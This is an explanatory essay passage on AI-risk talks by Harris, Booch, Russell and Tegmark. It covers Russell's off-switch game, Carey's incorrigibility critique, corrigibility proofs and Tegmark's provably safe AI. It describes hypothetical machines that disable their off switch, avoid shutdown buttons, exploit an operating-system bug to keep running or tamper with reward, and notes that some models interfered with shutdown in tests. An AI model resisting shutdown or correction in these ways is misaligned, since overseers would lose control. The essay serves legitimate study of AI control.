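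Harris's readers and podcast listeners probably account for a good part of the talk's six million views. The talk also reached people interested in robotics. Payne (2016) shared it on the site Robohub, in a post titled *Sam Harris*, with the comment "A thoughtful, long-term view." This is only one favourable response, and it is unclear whether Payne already agreed with Harris.

### Booch's case against fear

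Booch had much more engineering experience than Harris. He helped create the Unified Modeling Language, a standard way of drawing software designs, and led IBM's research on embodied cognition, which puts AI into robots and other physical objects. His reputation came from software engineering rather than machine learning, but he could speak about how engineers develop large systems and make them reliable.

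Booch began with HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. He had been working on a problem connected with NASA's plans for Mars. A radio signal takes about 13 minutes to get there, too long for controllers in Houston to deal with an emergency, so the sensible solution was to put mission control on board the spacecraft. Booch said he needed something very like HAL "but without the homicidal tendencies", and that building it was a hard engineering problem that people could solve.

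Booch's main argument was that people pass on their values to AI systems by training them. "We don't program them. We teach them," he said. To make a system recognise flowers, he shows it thousands of flowers. To make a legal assistant, he would teach it a body of law, along with the sense of mercy and justice that the law contains. He would trust the result at least as much as a well-trained person. He wasn't afraid of a lone criminal making such a system, because the training would take far more resources than an individual has.

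Booch told his audience that Bostrom expected AI systems to develop an insatiable thirst for information and eventually discover that they had goals contrary to human needs. This differs slightly from Bostrom's own TED talk, in which the bad goal came from people at the start. Both men wanted machines to learn human values, but Booch believed this would happen in the ordinary course of training, while Bostrom considered it an unsolved problem.

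Booch's own talk weakens his argument on this point. He had earlier listed what engineers could already build, including systems that set goals and carry out plans, but said of systems with an ethical and moral foundation, "This we must learn how to do." A few minutes later he gave that foundation as a reason not to be afraid. A system trained on law books may learn what mercy is without becoming merciful. *Turbo-Charging the Mind*, a 2017 Philosophy Talk blog post, asked whether he was too optimistic about the innocence of superintelligent AI.

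Booch made a better point when he said that "super knowing is very different than super doing". HAL could threaten the crew only because it controlled the whole ship. Booch argued that a superintelligence would need similar control of the world, and that nobody was building machines to direct the weather or the tides. It would also have to compete with people for resources, he said, and "we can always unplug them".

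Harris's three assumptions don't address this, because they concern intelligence and leave out power. Engineers also build AI in stages, rather than going straight from a chicken's intelligence to a god's. At each stage they test the system, fix it and decide what to connect it to. Booch could fairly ask Harris at which stage he expects everyone to stop paying attention.

Harris's best answer is that people will hand over control themselves. He expected companies and governments to see AI as a race, and in a race whatever is easier gets done first. Booch's spacecraft is a good example of people handing over control without a race. Nobody on that project wanted to be ruled by a machine, but the 13-minute delay was a sound engineering reason to let one run the ship. On Earth the reason is more often cost or convenience, and each time people give a system more to do, unplugging it becomes more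 disruptive.

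## Stuart Russell's TED talk of 2017 and Reith Lectures of 2021

Booch told his audience that people could always unplug a dangerous machine. Two months after his talk went online, Stuart Russell argued at TED that a conventional machine would have a reason to stop them. Bostrom and Harris had made similar arguments, but Russell also proposed a different kind of machine and offered a mathematical model of when it would let a person switch it off.

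### A critic from inside the field

Many AI researchers had learned the subject from Russell's textbook, which made him harder to dismiss than Bostrom, a philosopher, or Harris, a writer. Russell wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, and according to his TED biography, more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast introduced it as "the book from which most students around the world learn AI". A 2014 essay by Russell also became the basis of a question in surveys of machine learning researchers.

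Russell wanted AI research to continue. In his TED talk, he described what he called the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to a more intelligent species, and the gorillas would probably now regard this as a mistake. People could avoid the same mistake by giving up AI, but Russell said "I'm not having that," because he expected great benefits from AI and was an AI researcher himself.

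Russell's expertise was less helpful for predicting when human-level AI would arrive. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a podcast interview with Carroll from the time of the COVID-19 lockdowns, he said he expected it towards the end of the century, later than most of his colleagues did. He thought about half a dozen major breakthroughs were still missing. The forecasters Kokotajlo and Erdil both now expect it decades earlier. If Russell's estimate was too late, his warning is more urgent, but the reasoning behind it doesn't change, because it concerns how people design machines.

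### The standard model

Russell criticized what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which engineers build a machine that is good at achieving objectives and then give it one. The objective might be a destination for a route finder, a win for a Go program or a profit for a trading program. In his first Reith Lecture, Russell traced this approach to a definition from the 1950s, under which machines are intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their ..." (quoted in McCarty, 2021, *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*).

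The idea has a respectable history in economics. Russell gave Carroll the example of someone who prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage. This person would pay to swap plain for sausage, then sausage for pineapple, and then pineapple for the original plain pizza. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who avoids this and a few other kinds of inconsistency acts as if maximising a single number, called utility. Russell accepts the theorem but objects when an engineer writes down a number for the machine to maximise and assumes that it is the right one.

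Russell told Carroll that this was "an engineering mistake", since it works only if people specify their objectives perfectly. A passenger who says "take me to the airport" doesn't mean no matter what. If an earthquake has brought down the Bay Bridge, a human driver won't plunge into the water or take a 200-mile detour that arrives an hour after the flight has left. The driver understands these limits without being told, but a machine given only the stated objective has no information from which to infer them.

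More careful instructions don't necessarily solve this, because each new rule blocks one bad plan and the machine then looks for the best plan that remains. Russell imagined asking a very capable machine to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. The machine might get rid of the people who produce it. If the instruction also forbids killing anyone, the machine might spend decades persuading people on social media that having children is immoral.

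Willard McCarty, an emeritus professor at King's College London, objected that this definition of intelligence excludes many kinds that people treasure and redefines human beings in the image of machines. His complaint about the definition is fair, but it doesn't count against Russell's warning, because a machine that is good at achieving objectives can be dangerous even if it lacks everything else McCarty values.

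The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a more direct objection. According to Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), he doubts that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of the universe without testing it, or that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. Russell told Carroll that Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell were assuming that a sufficiently intelligent machine would benefit human beings. He asked why it wouldn't prefer to benefit Antarctic krill, which are far more numerous.

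That answers the point about misunderstanding, since a machine can understand what people want without aiming at it. The krill example doesn't answer the point about testing, which Booch had also made. Bostrom's example of a machine that makes people smile is a better answer, because the machine would have passed its early tests.

### Three principles and a cat

Russell's laboratory had a robot called the PR2 with a big red off switch on its back. He asked the TED audience to imagine giving it the single objective of fetching coffee. Since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", the robot would disable the switch, and it would probably also taser the other customers in Starbucks in case they interfered. He proposed to replace the fixed objective with three principles:

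1. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, by which he meant whatever people would prefer their lives to be like.
2. The robot doesn't know what those values are.
3. It learns about them mainly by observing the choices people make.

The robot places no value on its own survival, which breaks one of the laws Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots. It also has a reason to let a person switch it off. If someone reaches for the switch, the robot has probably been doing something wrong, and its goal is to avoid doing wrong even when it can't tell what "wrong" means. Being switched off also gives it information about what people want.

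Russell expected listeners to be uneasy about a robot that learned from their behaviour, and he admitted to raiding the fridge at night. A robot built to his design would try to understand why people behave as they do rather than copy them. For example, if a passport official took bribes to pay for his children's schooling, the robot would help send the children to school.

Russell said that weighing up many people's conflicting preferences was probably the hardest part for an AI researcher. He imagined a digital assistant reminding him that his wedding anniversary clashed with a meeting with a secretary-general, whose plane it had already delayed to solve the problem. He then imagined coming home hungry to a robot that declined to make dinner because people in South Sudan were in greater need, and left. The assistant gives too much weight to its owner's household, while the robot gives it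 too little. Russell said that economists and moral philosophers had studied such trade-offs and that he wanted their help, but he didn't propose a rule.

Russell gave two reasons for optimism. First, machines would have an enormous amount of writing to learn from, most of it about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". Language models have since learned from such writing. Second, companies have a strong commercial incentive to get values right long before superintelligence. He gave the example of a domestic robot with hungry children to feed and an empty fridge, which might cook the family cat because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. He argued that one headline about such an incident would destroy the industry.

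The incentive is real, but it works best for mistakes that customers can see. In the first Reith Lecture, Russell described a profitable mistake in social media. Designers expected their algorithms to show users more of what they already liked. According to the New Statesman (2021), he said the algorithms instead learned to change users' minds, because people with more extreme preferences were more predictable and so easier to supply with things they would click on. Researchers disagree about how much recommendation systems have pushed people to extremes, but if Russell was right, companies can profit from a misspecified objective for years, which weakens the argument from the cat.

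### The off-switch game

The theorem Russell mentioned on stage comes from a model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper he co-authored. In the model, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person who might stop it, switch itself off, or tell the person what it proposes and wait for them to allow the action or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows how good the action would be.

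Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Suppose also that the person never makes a mistake.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot waits because the person knows something it doesn't, so it needs no built-in obedience.

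Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. With a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof assumes that the person's decision tracks the action's value. If lightning struck the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to protect itself.

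Real people fall somewhere between a perfect judge and lightning. Let *e* be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision. A good action now goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one slips through with probability *e*, so:

value of waiting = 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*

If the person makes one mistake in ten, waiting is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting at once. Waiting is better only while the person's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4.

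A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for a judge's decision, even if the judge is perfect, because it expects 10 either way. If the judge ever makes mistakes, the robot expects less than 10 from waiting, so it prefers to act.

These cases follow a general rule that applies when the possible gain and loss are equal. Let *p* be the probability the robot assigns to the action being good, and suppose that *p* is above a half. Then waiting is better than acting when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which is the probability that the robot would be wrong to go ahead. The robot therefore defers only to someone it expects to make fewer mistakes than it would make alone.

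Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a slightly more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. They represented the robot's belief about the value of the action as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from waiting is then:

gain = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance that the person overrules the robot

Responsiveness is the average increase in the chance that the person will allow an action when the action becomes slightly better. The robot gains more from waiting when it is less certain and when the person judges better, and it gains less when its estimate strongly favors or opposes the action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a solution for any belief and any pattern of human error. In that solution, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

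Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Making it less certain than that gives it more reason to wait but lowers its value to the customer, and a robot made as uncertain as possible would be useless. The loss of value is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, so a general household robot would lose more than a coffee machine.

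Russell told the TED audience that they would be "provably better off" with a machine of this kind. The theorem supports this claim if the person judges rationally and the robot's beliefs about human values are sound. Russell did not attach these conditions to his claim, so "provably" was too strong.

The off-switch game has one decision and one piece of information. Russell's group had already described a larger family of problems, which it called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and now usually calls assistance games. In these games, a person and a machine share the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine learns over many turns from what the person does, and the person has a reason to teach it, for example by switching it off.

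### The machine that has learned enough

After the talk, Chris Anderson asked Russell what would stop a superintelligent robot from rewriting its own programming if it read that knowledge is better than ignorance. Russell answered that the robot should learn more, and that it would "only become more certain as it becomes more correct". He added that it would also learn to allow for bias in what it read, since books are mostly about kings and princes and "elite white male people doing stuff".

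Anderson's concern has a mathematical basis. As the robot's uncertainty falls to zero, so does its reason to wait. A machine that has learned everything it can from a person has no further use for that person's opinion, and it can ignore the off switch when it is most capable. The Arbital article "Problem of fully updated deference" covers this difficulty.

Russell's answer is satisfactory if a machine is certain of what people want only when it is right. A machine that knew exactly what people wanted would do it, and they would seldom need the off switch. They might still need it sometimes because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a machine with perfect knowledge of someone's values may lack a fact that the person has, and so choose something the person knows to be disastrous.

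The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's preferences only by giving the person access to the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. Russell had just described such a source to his audience when he said that machines would read everything people had ever written.

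### A wrong model

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argued against the assumption that a machine is correct when it is certain. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky action, worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which case it is. There is a 90% chance that the programmers gave the machine the right formula, and a 10% chance that they typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54.

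The faulty machine uses what the person says to identify correctly that it is in the second case. It takes the risky action anyway, because that action scores higher on its formula in both cases. This happens in 5 per cent of games and lowers the person's average score over all games by 2.5 points. The other 95 per cent can add at most 1.9 points to that average, so the person loses on average whatever orders they give.

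An off switch makes no difference if the faulty machine can decide whether to obey it, because the machine treats a shutdown order as more evidence about which case it is in and would make the same decision in either case. Carey then supposed that the programmers had hard-wired the machine to obey a shutdown order. The person could now ask for the safe action and switch the machine off if it did something else, which gives an average gain of 0.9.

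Hard-wiring works only while the machine can't avoid the button. If the faulty machine can take a route on which nobody has a chance to press the button, it will. Carey tried two repairs. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes even a machine without the fault shut down when nobody wants it to. The second gives the machine exactly the reward it would have earned by carrying on, which removes its reason to resist once it reaches the button. But if avoiding the button brings even a trivial gain, perhaps because the machine can use the button's parts for something else, the machine will still avoid it.

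Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew about this gap, since they had listed misspecified models as a subject for future work. Carey argued that making the machine uncertain about its formula as well would not be enough, because it would need to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and nobody can compute that. He wanted a small, separate shutdown module that programmers could check rigorously, and a machine with no incentive to remove it. He wrote that until somebody built this, the theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button", though he thought it might be possible within Russell's framework.

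Five months earlier, Anderson had asked whether the robot could be hard-wired to comply whenever any human tried to switch it off. "Absolutely not," Russell said. "That would be a terrible idea." He gave the example of a self-driving car taking a five-year-old to preschool, where the child could switch the car off on the road. The example shows the problem with a rule that covers every human, but it is a weak objection to Carey's proposal, because engineers can put a switch where a parent can reach it and a child can't.

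Later work also supports separating the off switch from the machine's other goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a proof that a machine maximising a single stream of reward can't be fully corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, in every situation where it can tamper with that reward. The paper proposes giving the machine several rewards in strict order, so that it considers its task only after it has satisfied the rewards for safety. Russell's machine should have less incentive to tamper, because it aims at what people want rather than at a signal it receives. Engineers would still have to turn that aim into a program without an error like the plus sign in Carey's example.

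### Irrational people

The example of the five-year-old shows another difficulty. Russell told Anderson that a robot would have to understand how sensible each person was, and that "the more rational the person, the more willing you are to be switched off". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier used almost the same example, and said that a toddler would struggle to recognise a fault in the car's driving.

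In the numerical example, the robot defers only when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Suppose adults make the wrong decision one time in twenty, and a superintelligence believes it would be wrong one time in a thousand. It will treat adults as the car treats the child. By its own measure it is helping them, and it may even be right, but people would still have lost control. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who each see only part of the situation. A person who can't see what the machine sees will probably make more mistakes, which widens the gap in error rates.

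Irrational behaviour also makes people's values harder to learn. Russell said that Lee Sedol, the Go champion whom a computer had beaten the year before, played losing moves but did not want to lose. To understand him, a machine would need a model of human thinking that included the brain's limits. Russell called it "a very complicated model" but believed that researchers could work on it. However, behaviour alone doesn't reveal which model is right. Somebody who always loses at Go might be a bad player or might enjoy losing, so a machine has to assume something about the player's ability to learn what the player wants, or the reverse.

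### How far language models use the design

Today's language models only partly use Russell's ideas. Developers first train a model to predict text. They then usually ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model to predict these preferences. Russell had this kind of learning from people's choices in mind. But once the second model is ready, developers train the language model to give answers that it scores as highly as possible. This is still what Russell calls the "standard model", except that the objective is learned instead of handwritten.

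For programming and mathematics, developers also reward models for passing automatic tests, and there the objective is as fixed as in Go. A language model may ask whether the user really wants to delete a file because its training encouraged such questions. This resembles Russell's humility, but nothing in the usual method requires the model to track a range of possible human values or calculate what it would gain by deferring. Researchers have recently tested whether models let people shut them down, and some models interfered in some tests.

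The approach saw limited use partly because it required a great deal of new work. In slides for another lecture, Russell noted that the basic theory still had to handle many people at once and people who aren't rational. Researchers would also have to "rebuild each area of AI", including search, planning and reinforcement learning, because existing methods assume a known objective. Companies found that they could make useful products without doing this work.

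### The Reith Lectures

Stuart Russell was the first computer scientist to give the Reith Lectures, which began in 1948 with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) announced that the lectures would take place in four cities, with the journalist Anita Anand as chair. They aired on radio between 1 and 22 December. The summary here draws on World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, which is a partisan source but a straightforward guide to their content.

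| Lecture | Venue | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| The biggest event in human history | Alan Turing Institute, British Library, London | General-purpose AI could make everyone prosperous, but the standard model makes it dangerous |
| AI in warfare | Whitworth Hall, Manchester | Governments should ban weapons that select and kill people without human supervision |
| AI in the economy | Edinburgh | General-purpose AI would reduce employment in almost every sector |
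| AI: a future for humans | National Innovation Centre for Data, Newcastle | Machines should be uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour |

Only the first and last lectures were mainly about loss of control. In the lecture on the economy, Russell discussed John Maynard Keynes's idea of technological unemployment and said he knew of no near-term answer to growing inequality except redistribution. Inequality would remain a problem even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

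In Newcastle he returned to the three principles, but now spoke of preferences rather than values. According to Prospect, he described the machine as "initially" uncertain about those preferences, which allows for learning. He had also become less confident about commercial incentives. He still thought companies would want to avoid scandals and compensation claims, but he said each wanted to be first to market, so the industry needed codes of conduct.

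According to the World Socialist Movement's summary, the machine always allows people to switch it off. Russell had called that rule a terrible idea in 2017. In the theory, whether the machine allows it depends on how certain the machine is and how well the person judges. A listener could easily come away from the lectures believing in a stronger guarantee than the mathematics provides.

### The experts in the room

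Bostrom sat in the audience for the first lecture. The second drew specialists with practical knowledge of its subject, and Scott, in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, timed how long each of them spoke. Air Commodore David Rowland, a strategist in the Ministry of Defence, spoke for 80 seconds. Steven Meers, head of the AI laboratory at the government's defence science agency, spoke for 102 seconds, and Keith Dear, who worked on AI for Fujitsu's defence business, for 101. Seven other audience members spoke for about two and a half minutes in total. Russell spoke for almost 43 minutes, or 74 per cent of the programme.

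Scott, who teaches at De Montfort University and writes about cyber warfare, thought this gave the appearance of a debate without the substance. Russell had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years and had helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill people. Scott complained that the title described a lecture on AI in warfare, but Russell discussed only the weapons he wanted to ban. Scott expected armies to use AI mostly for supplies, maintenance and sensor data analysis.

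Scott's criticism of the lecture's scope is stronger than the complaint about airtime, since a lecturer is supposed to do most of the talking. The lecture covered killer drones in detail but left out driverless supply trucks, which Scott thought armies were more likely to use in the near future.

Another specialist, the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus, disagreed with Russell about the weapons themselves. In the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military* (2021), he doubted that small autonomous weapons should be classed with land mines or weapons of mass destruction, because people can use any weapon to kill indiscriminately. He was more worried that robots would help states fight in space, at the poles and in the deep oceans. Russell's knowledge of AI helps him judge what engineers can build, but whether governments would keep to a ban is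 a question about states and treaties, on which Leveringhaus and the officers in Manchester deserved at least as much of a hearing.

Russell later cited the lecture when he gave evidence on AI weapons to a UK parliamentary committee. He said his argument was "not about the general morality of defence research".

### What an hour made possible

Before his final lecture, Russell said that AI was everywhere in the media "yet the opportunities for in-depth explanation are few" (quoted in UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives*, 2021). He had spoken for less than 16 minutes at TED before Anderson's questions, but had nearly three times as long for a single subject in Manchester.

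Russell used much of the extra time in the Reith Lectures to separate dangers that short talks tend to treat as one. Harris, for example, had dealt with unemployment, war and loss of control in a few minutes in 2016. A drone that kills the person its owner chose, a machine that takes someone's job and a machine that nobody can switch off are different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Russell could also explain the standard model through something his listeners used every day, so they could see how a misspecified objective might do harm without having to imagine a superintelligence.

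Listeners to the Reith Lectures also benefited from hearing Russell respond to specialists in the audience who knew more than he did about some part of his subject. But who asked the questions mattered more than the length of the programme. At TED, Anderson had less than two minutes, and he used them to ask what happens when the machine becomes certain and why nobody should simply hard-wire it to obey.

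## Max Tegmark's TED talks of 2018 and 2023

In 2023 Max Tegmark asked a TED audience to rely on proofs about what a piece of software can and can't do, whereas Russell's theorem concerned a machine's reasons for letting people switch it off. In his first TED talk, in 2018, Tegmark mostly asked people to decide what future they wanted and to plan for it, and he did not mention proofs.

### A rocket and a rising sea

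Tegmark organized his 2018 talk around a comparison between AI and a rocket, which he took from his friend Jaan Tallinn. A rocket needs a powerful engine, but its builders also have to steer it and decide where to go. Tegmark discussed AI's power first, then how to steer it, then where it should take us.

To explain AI's power, Tegmark described a landscape in which each place is a task. The height of the ground represents how hard it is for AI to match people at that task, and the sea level represents what AI can already do. The sea rises as AI improves, so he advised his audience to avoid "careers at the waterfront". If the water covers everything, AI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as matching human intelligence at all tasks. AI would then do most of the work of improving AI. He was more cautious than Good about an intelligence explosion, calling it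 a "controversial possibility" where Good had written "unquestionably".

The landscape allows for uneven abilities, unlike Bostrom's line from the village idiot to Ed Witten. Tegmark still described AI this way in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), saying it was better than people at speaking 200 languages but well below them at certain other tasks. The landscape doesn't show how fast the sea will rise or whether it will stop, so he relied on experts for that. In 2018 he said that the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected AGI to take hundreds of years, but that most AI researchers expected it within decades. By 2025 he gave the range of opinion as two, five or ten years.

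### Safety engineering and the Asilomar principles

People have usually made technology safer by learning from accidents. After many car crashes, for example, they invented the seat belt and the airbag. Tegmark called this "a lousy strategy" for nuclear weapons and AGI, because people might not survive the first serious mistake. When critics accused him of scaremongering, he replied that MIT called what he was doing safety engineering. Before Apollo 11, NASA had worked through everything that could go wrong when putting people on top of explosive fuel tanks, and he wanted AGI developers to do the same.

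Describing a possible disaster is a normal part of engineering, so this is a fair answer to the charge of scaremongering. But NASA also learned from accidents. A fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a ground test in 1967, and engineers redesigned the spacecraft before anyone flew to the Moon. They also had years of experience with smaller rockets. If the designers of AGI get no second attempt, they will have to foresee faults with much less experience.

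In an earlier interview with Pogue, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark compared warning about AI to explaining the danger of nuclear weapons in 1925. Physicists had not yet discovered the neutron, let alone fission, so engineers could have done almost nothing with such a warning, though diplomats might have made better use of the time.

Tegmark then turned to a set of 23 principles from a conference that the Future of Life Institute had held at Asilomar, California, in 2017. He said that more than 1,000 AI researchers and industry leaders had signed them, and he presented three:

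- **Weapons.** Countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Biologists and chemists had pushed successfully for bans on biological and chemical weapons, and he said most AI researchers wanted something similar.
- **Inequality.** Societies should reduce any inequality of income that AI causes. If AI makes the economy much larger and people still can't divide the gains so that everyone is better off, he said, "then shame on us".
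- **Safety research.** Governments and companies should invest much more in making AI systems trustworthy.

He introduced the principle on safety research by asking everyone whose computer had ever crashed to raise a hand, then moved on to value alignment. Instead of Harris's ants, he used the example of the West African black rhino, which people had driven extinct without hating it. To avoid ending up like the rhinos, he said, people would have to make machines understand human goals, adopt them and keep them.

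Tegmark's credentials were in physics. His TED biography mentions more than 200 technical papers "on topics from cosmology to AI", and he said in *Max Tegmark*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that he had moved his MIT research from physics to machine learning, apparently around 2016. His greater advantage was that he could bring AI researchers together. He was president of the institute whose Puerto Rico conference had led to the open letter of 2015, and after Asilomar he could present safety research as something AI researchers had asked for, instead of as one physicist's opinion. In *AI Insight Forum* (2023), his written statement for a US Senate forum, he put his title at the institute above his professorship.

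As with the open letter, researchers could sign the principles without worrying about loss of control, and those on weapons and inequality would make sense even if AGI never arrived. Agreement at a conference also depends on who is invited. In *WIRED*, Kelly (2017) described a recent conference at which nine leading experts all agreed that superhuman AI was inevitable and not far away. He was unimpressed, and argued that the takeover scenario rested on five assumptions that lacked evidence.

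Tegmark called the destination of AI development "the elephant in the room". People could keep a superintelligence under control "like an enslaved god", but its owners might abuse their power or it might break out. They could let AI replace humanity as its worthy descendants, but those descendants might be unconscious. Giving up advanced technology would leave people vulnerable to the next asteroid or supervolcano. Tegmark preferred a superintelligence that shared human values, though he did not explain how to build one. He said it would let people choose from every kind of society, from the pious to the hedonistic.

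### The change of tone

Tegmark was gloomier in his second talk, *How to Keep AI Under Control*, which TED released as a ten-minute podcast in December 2023. He recalled his earlier warning and said events had gone even worse than he had expected, with AI flooding much more of his landscape and governments doing little to regulate the companies. In 2018 he had quoted researchers on when AGI might arrive, but this time he quoted the heads of AI companies on how dangerous it might be. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, put the risk of disaster at 10 to 25 per cent.

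Tegmark had also changed his mind about superintelligence, or at least about how quickly to build it. In 2018 he had offered a future in which a friendly superintelligence would leave humanity limited "merely by the laws of physics". In the closing part of the 2023 talk, which Kekenet transcribed, he said that most of the benefits people were excited about didn't require superintelligence. "So let's not pause AI," he said. "Let's just pause the reckless race to super-intelligence." He compared that race to Icarus flying towards the sun.

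Tegmark thought that testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour was not enough, because a superintelligent adversary might get round any safeguard that merely worked in tests. He wanted systems that people could prove safe, an idea he and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set out that September in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023).

### How a proof covers every case

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. On stage, Tegmark used the example of addition in binary, where every number is a string of 0s and 1s. His group trained a neural network to add, used another tool to turn what the network had learned into a Python program, and proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly.

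Testing could not have established this, because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of 64-digit binary numbers, and a computer checking a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to check them all. A proof can cover all of these pairs and all longer numbers in a few lines.

The specification is that the number the program writes must equal the sum of the two numbers it reads. The program works from right to left, as a child does on paper. In each column it counts the 1s, including any carry from the column before, then writes a digit and passes on a carry:

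| 1s in the column | Digit written | Carry passed on | Digit + 2 × carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A carry counts double because the next column is worth twice as much. The first and last columns of the table always agree, so the program never loses or adds anything. After *k* columns, this equation should therefore hold:

first number so far + second number so far = answer so far + carry × 2^*k*

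It holds before the program starts, when everything is zero. The table shows that if it holds after one column, it also holds after the next, so it holds for numbers of any length. At the end the program writes the last carry at the front of the answer, which is then the correct sum.

For a computer to check this argument, somebody has to break it into tiny steps, each of which names the rule and the earlier lines it uses. A proof checker then only has to confirm that each line follows. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes just 300 lines of Python. That is longer than the program for addition, but the checker can also check a proof about a program a million lines long. As Tegmark (2023) put it in *Provably Safe AI*, recognising a needle is much easier than finding it in a haystack. People needn't trust the AI that wrote the program and the proof,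 because the checker will reject a false proof whoever wrote it. For the demonstration, the group used Dafny, a much larger verification tool, so they had to trust more than 300 lines.

### The "only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to discover useful methods and turn them into "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Chips would run only this kind of code. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and no AI would write the program that checks the proofs. The finished programs would generally not be neural networks, which learn well but are too messy inside to prove much about. If an AI system couldn't write down what it had learned, a second one would examine its network and extract the method. This step builds on mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study how a network computes its answers.

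Suppose terrorists ask an AI system to help them spread a deadly virus. Under the proposal, the design software would produce only designs it could prove safe for humans, the DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off. An attacker would have to defeat all of these barriers.

Tegmark and Omohundro argued that only proof could guarantee safety. They reasoned that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it do harm, and a hostile superintelligence may find it. They wrote that other evidence is not enough because an adversary can fake it.

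The argument shows that a perfectly safe computer has a proof of its safety, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. It also supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI", because people control many dangerous things without a guarantee, as NASA did when it flew Apollo 11 without proof that it would come back.

### Midas with a proof

Formal verification doesn't remove the problem of misspecified objectives, because somebody still has to write down what the machine should and shouldn't do. For example, a machine could be proven to meet the specification that everything Midas touches turns to gold, and Midas would still starve because his food would turn to gold too.

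In *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, Mayer (2023) objected to the TED talk by asking how anyone would formally specify that humans should not be killed, when nobody knows how to define even a human in a formal language. Mayer contrasted this with addition and chess, which are easy to specify. A programmer can specify a chess player exactly because the rules define everything in its world.

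The model of the world may be wrong too. Mayer imagined a program proven to switch itself off within a day. It exploits a bug in the operating system of the ordinary computer it runs on, rewrites itself and keeps running. The proof contained no error, but it didn't cover the operating system. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Bugs in operating systems are a more pressing worry because people find them much more often than new laws of physics.

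Tegmark and Omohundro had partial answers to both points. They suggested starting with requirements that are easier to specify than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. For the physical world, they wanted researchers to approximate each device as a computation and calculate how wrong the approximation could be. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the device's secret keys. They listed the work on hardware among their open problems, so they had only a plan for answering the objection.

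The plan is most convincing for narrow limits. A chip that runs only approved programs needs a much shorter specification than a machine that must respect everything people value. The DNA synthesiser is harder, because specifying that its products must be "safe for humans" requires a great deal of biology. Even a simple rule can fail because of the people who apply it. Tegmark and Omohundro report that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000". A proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code would have been valid but would have offered little protection.

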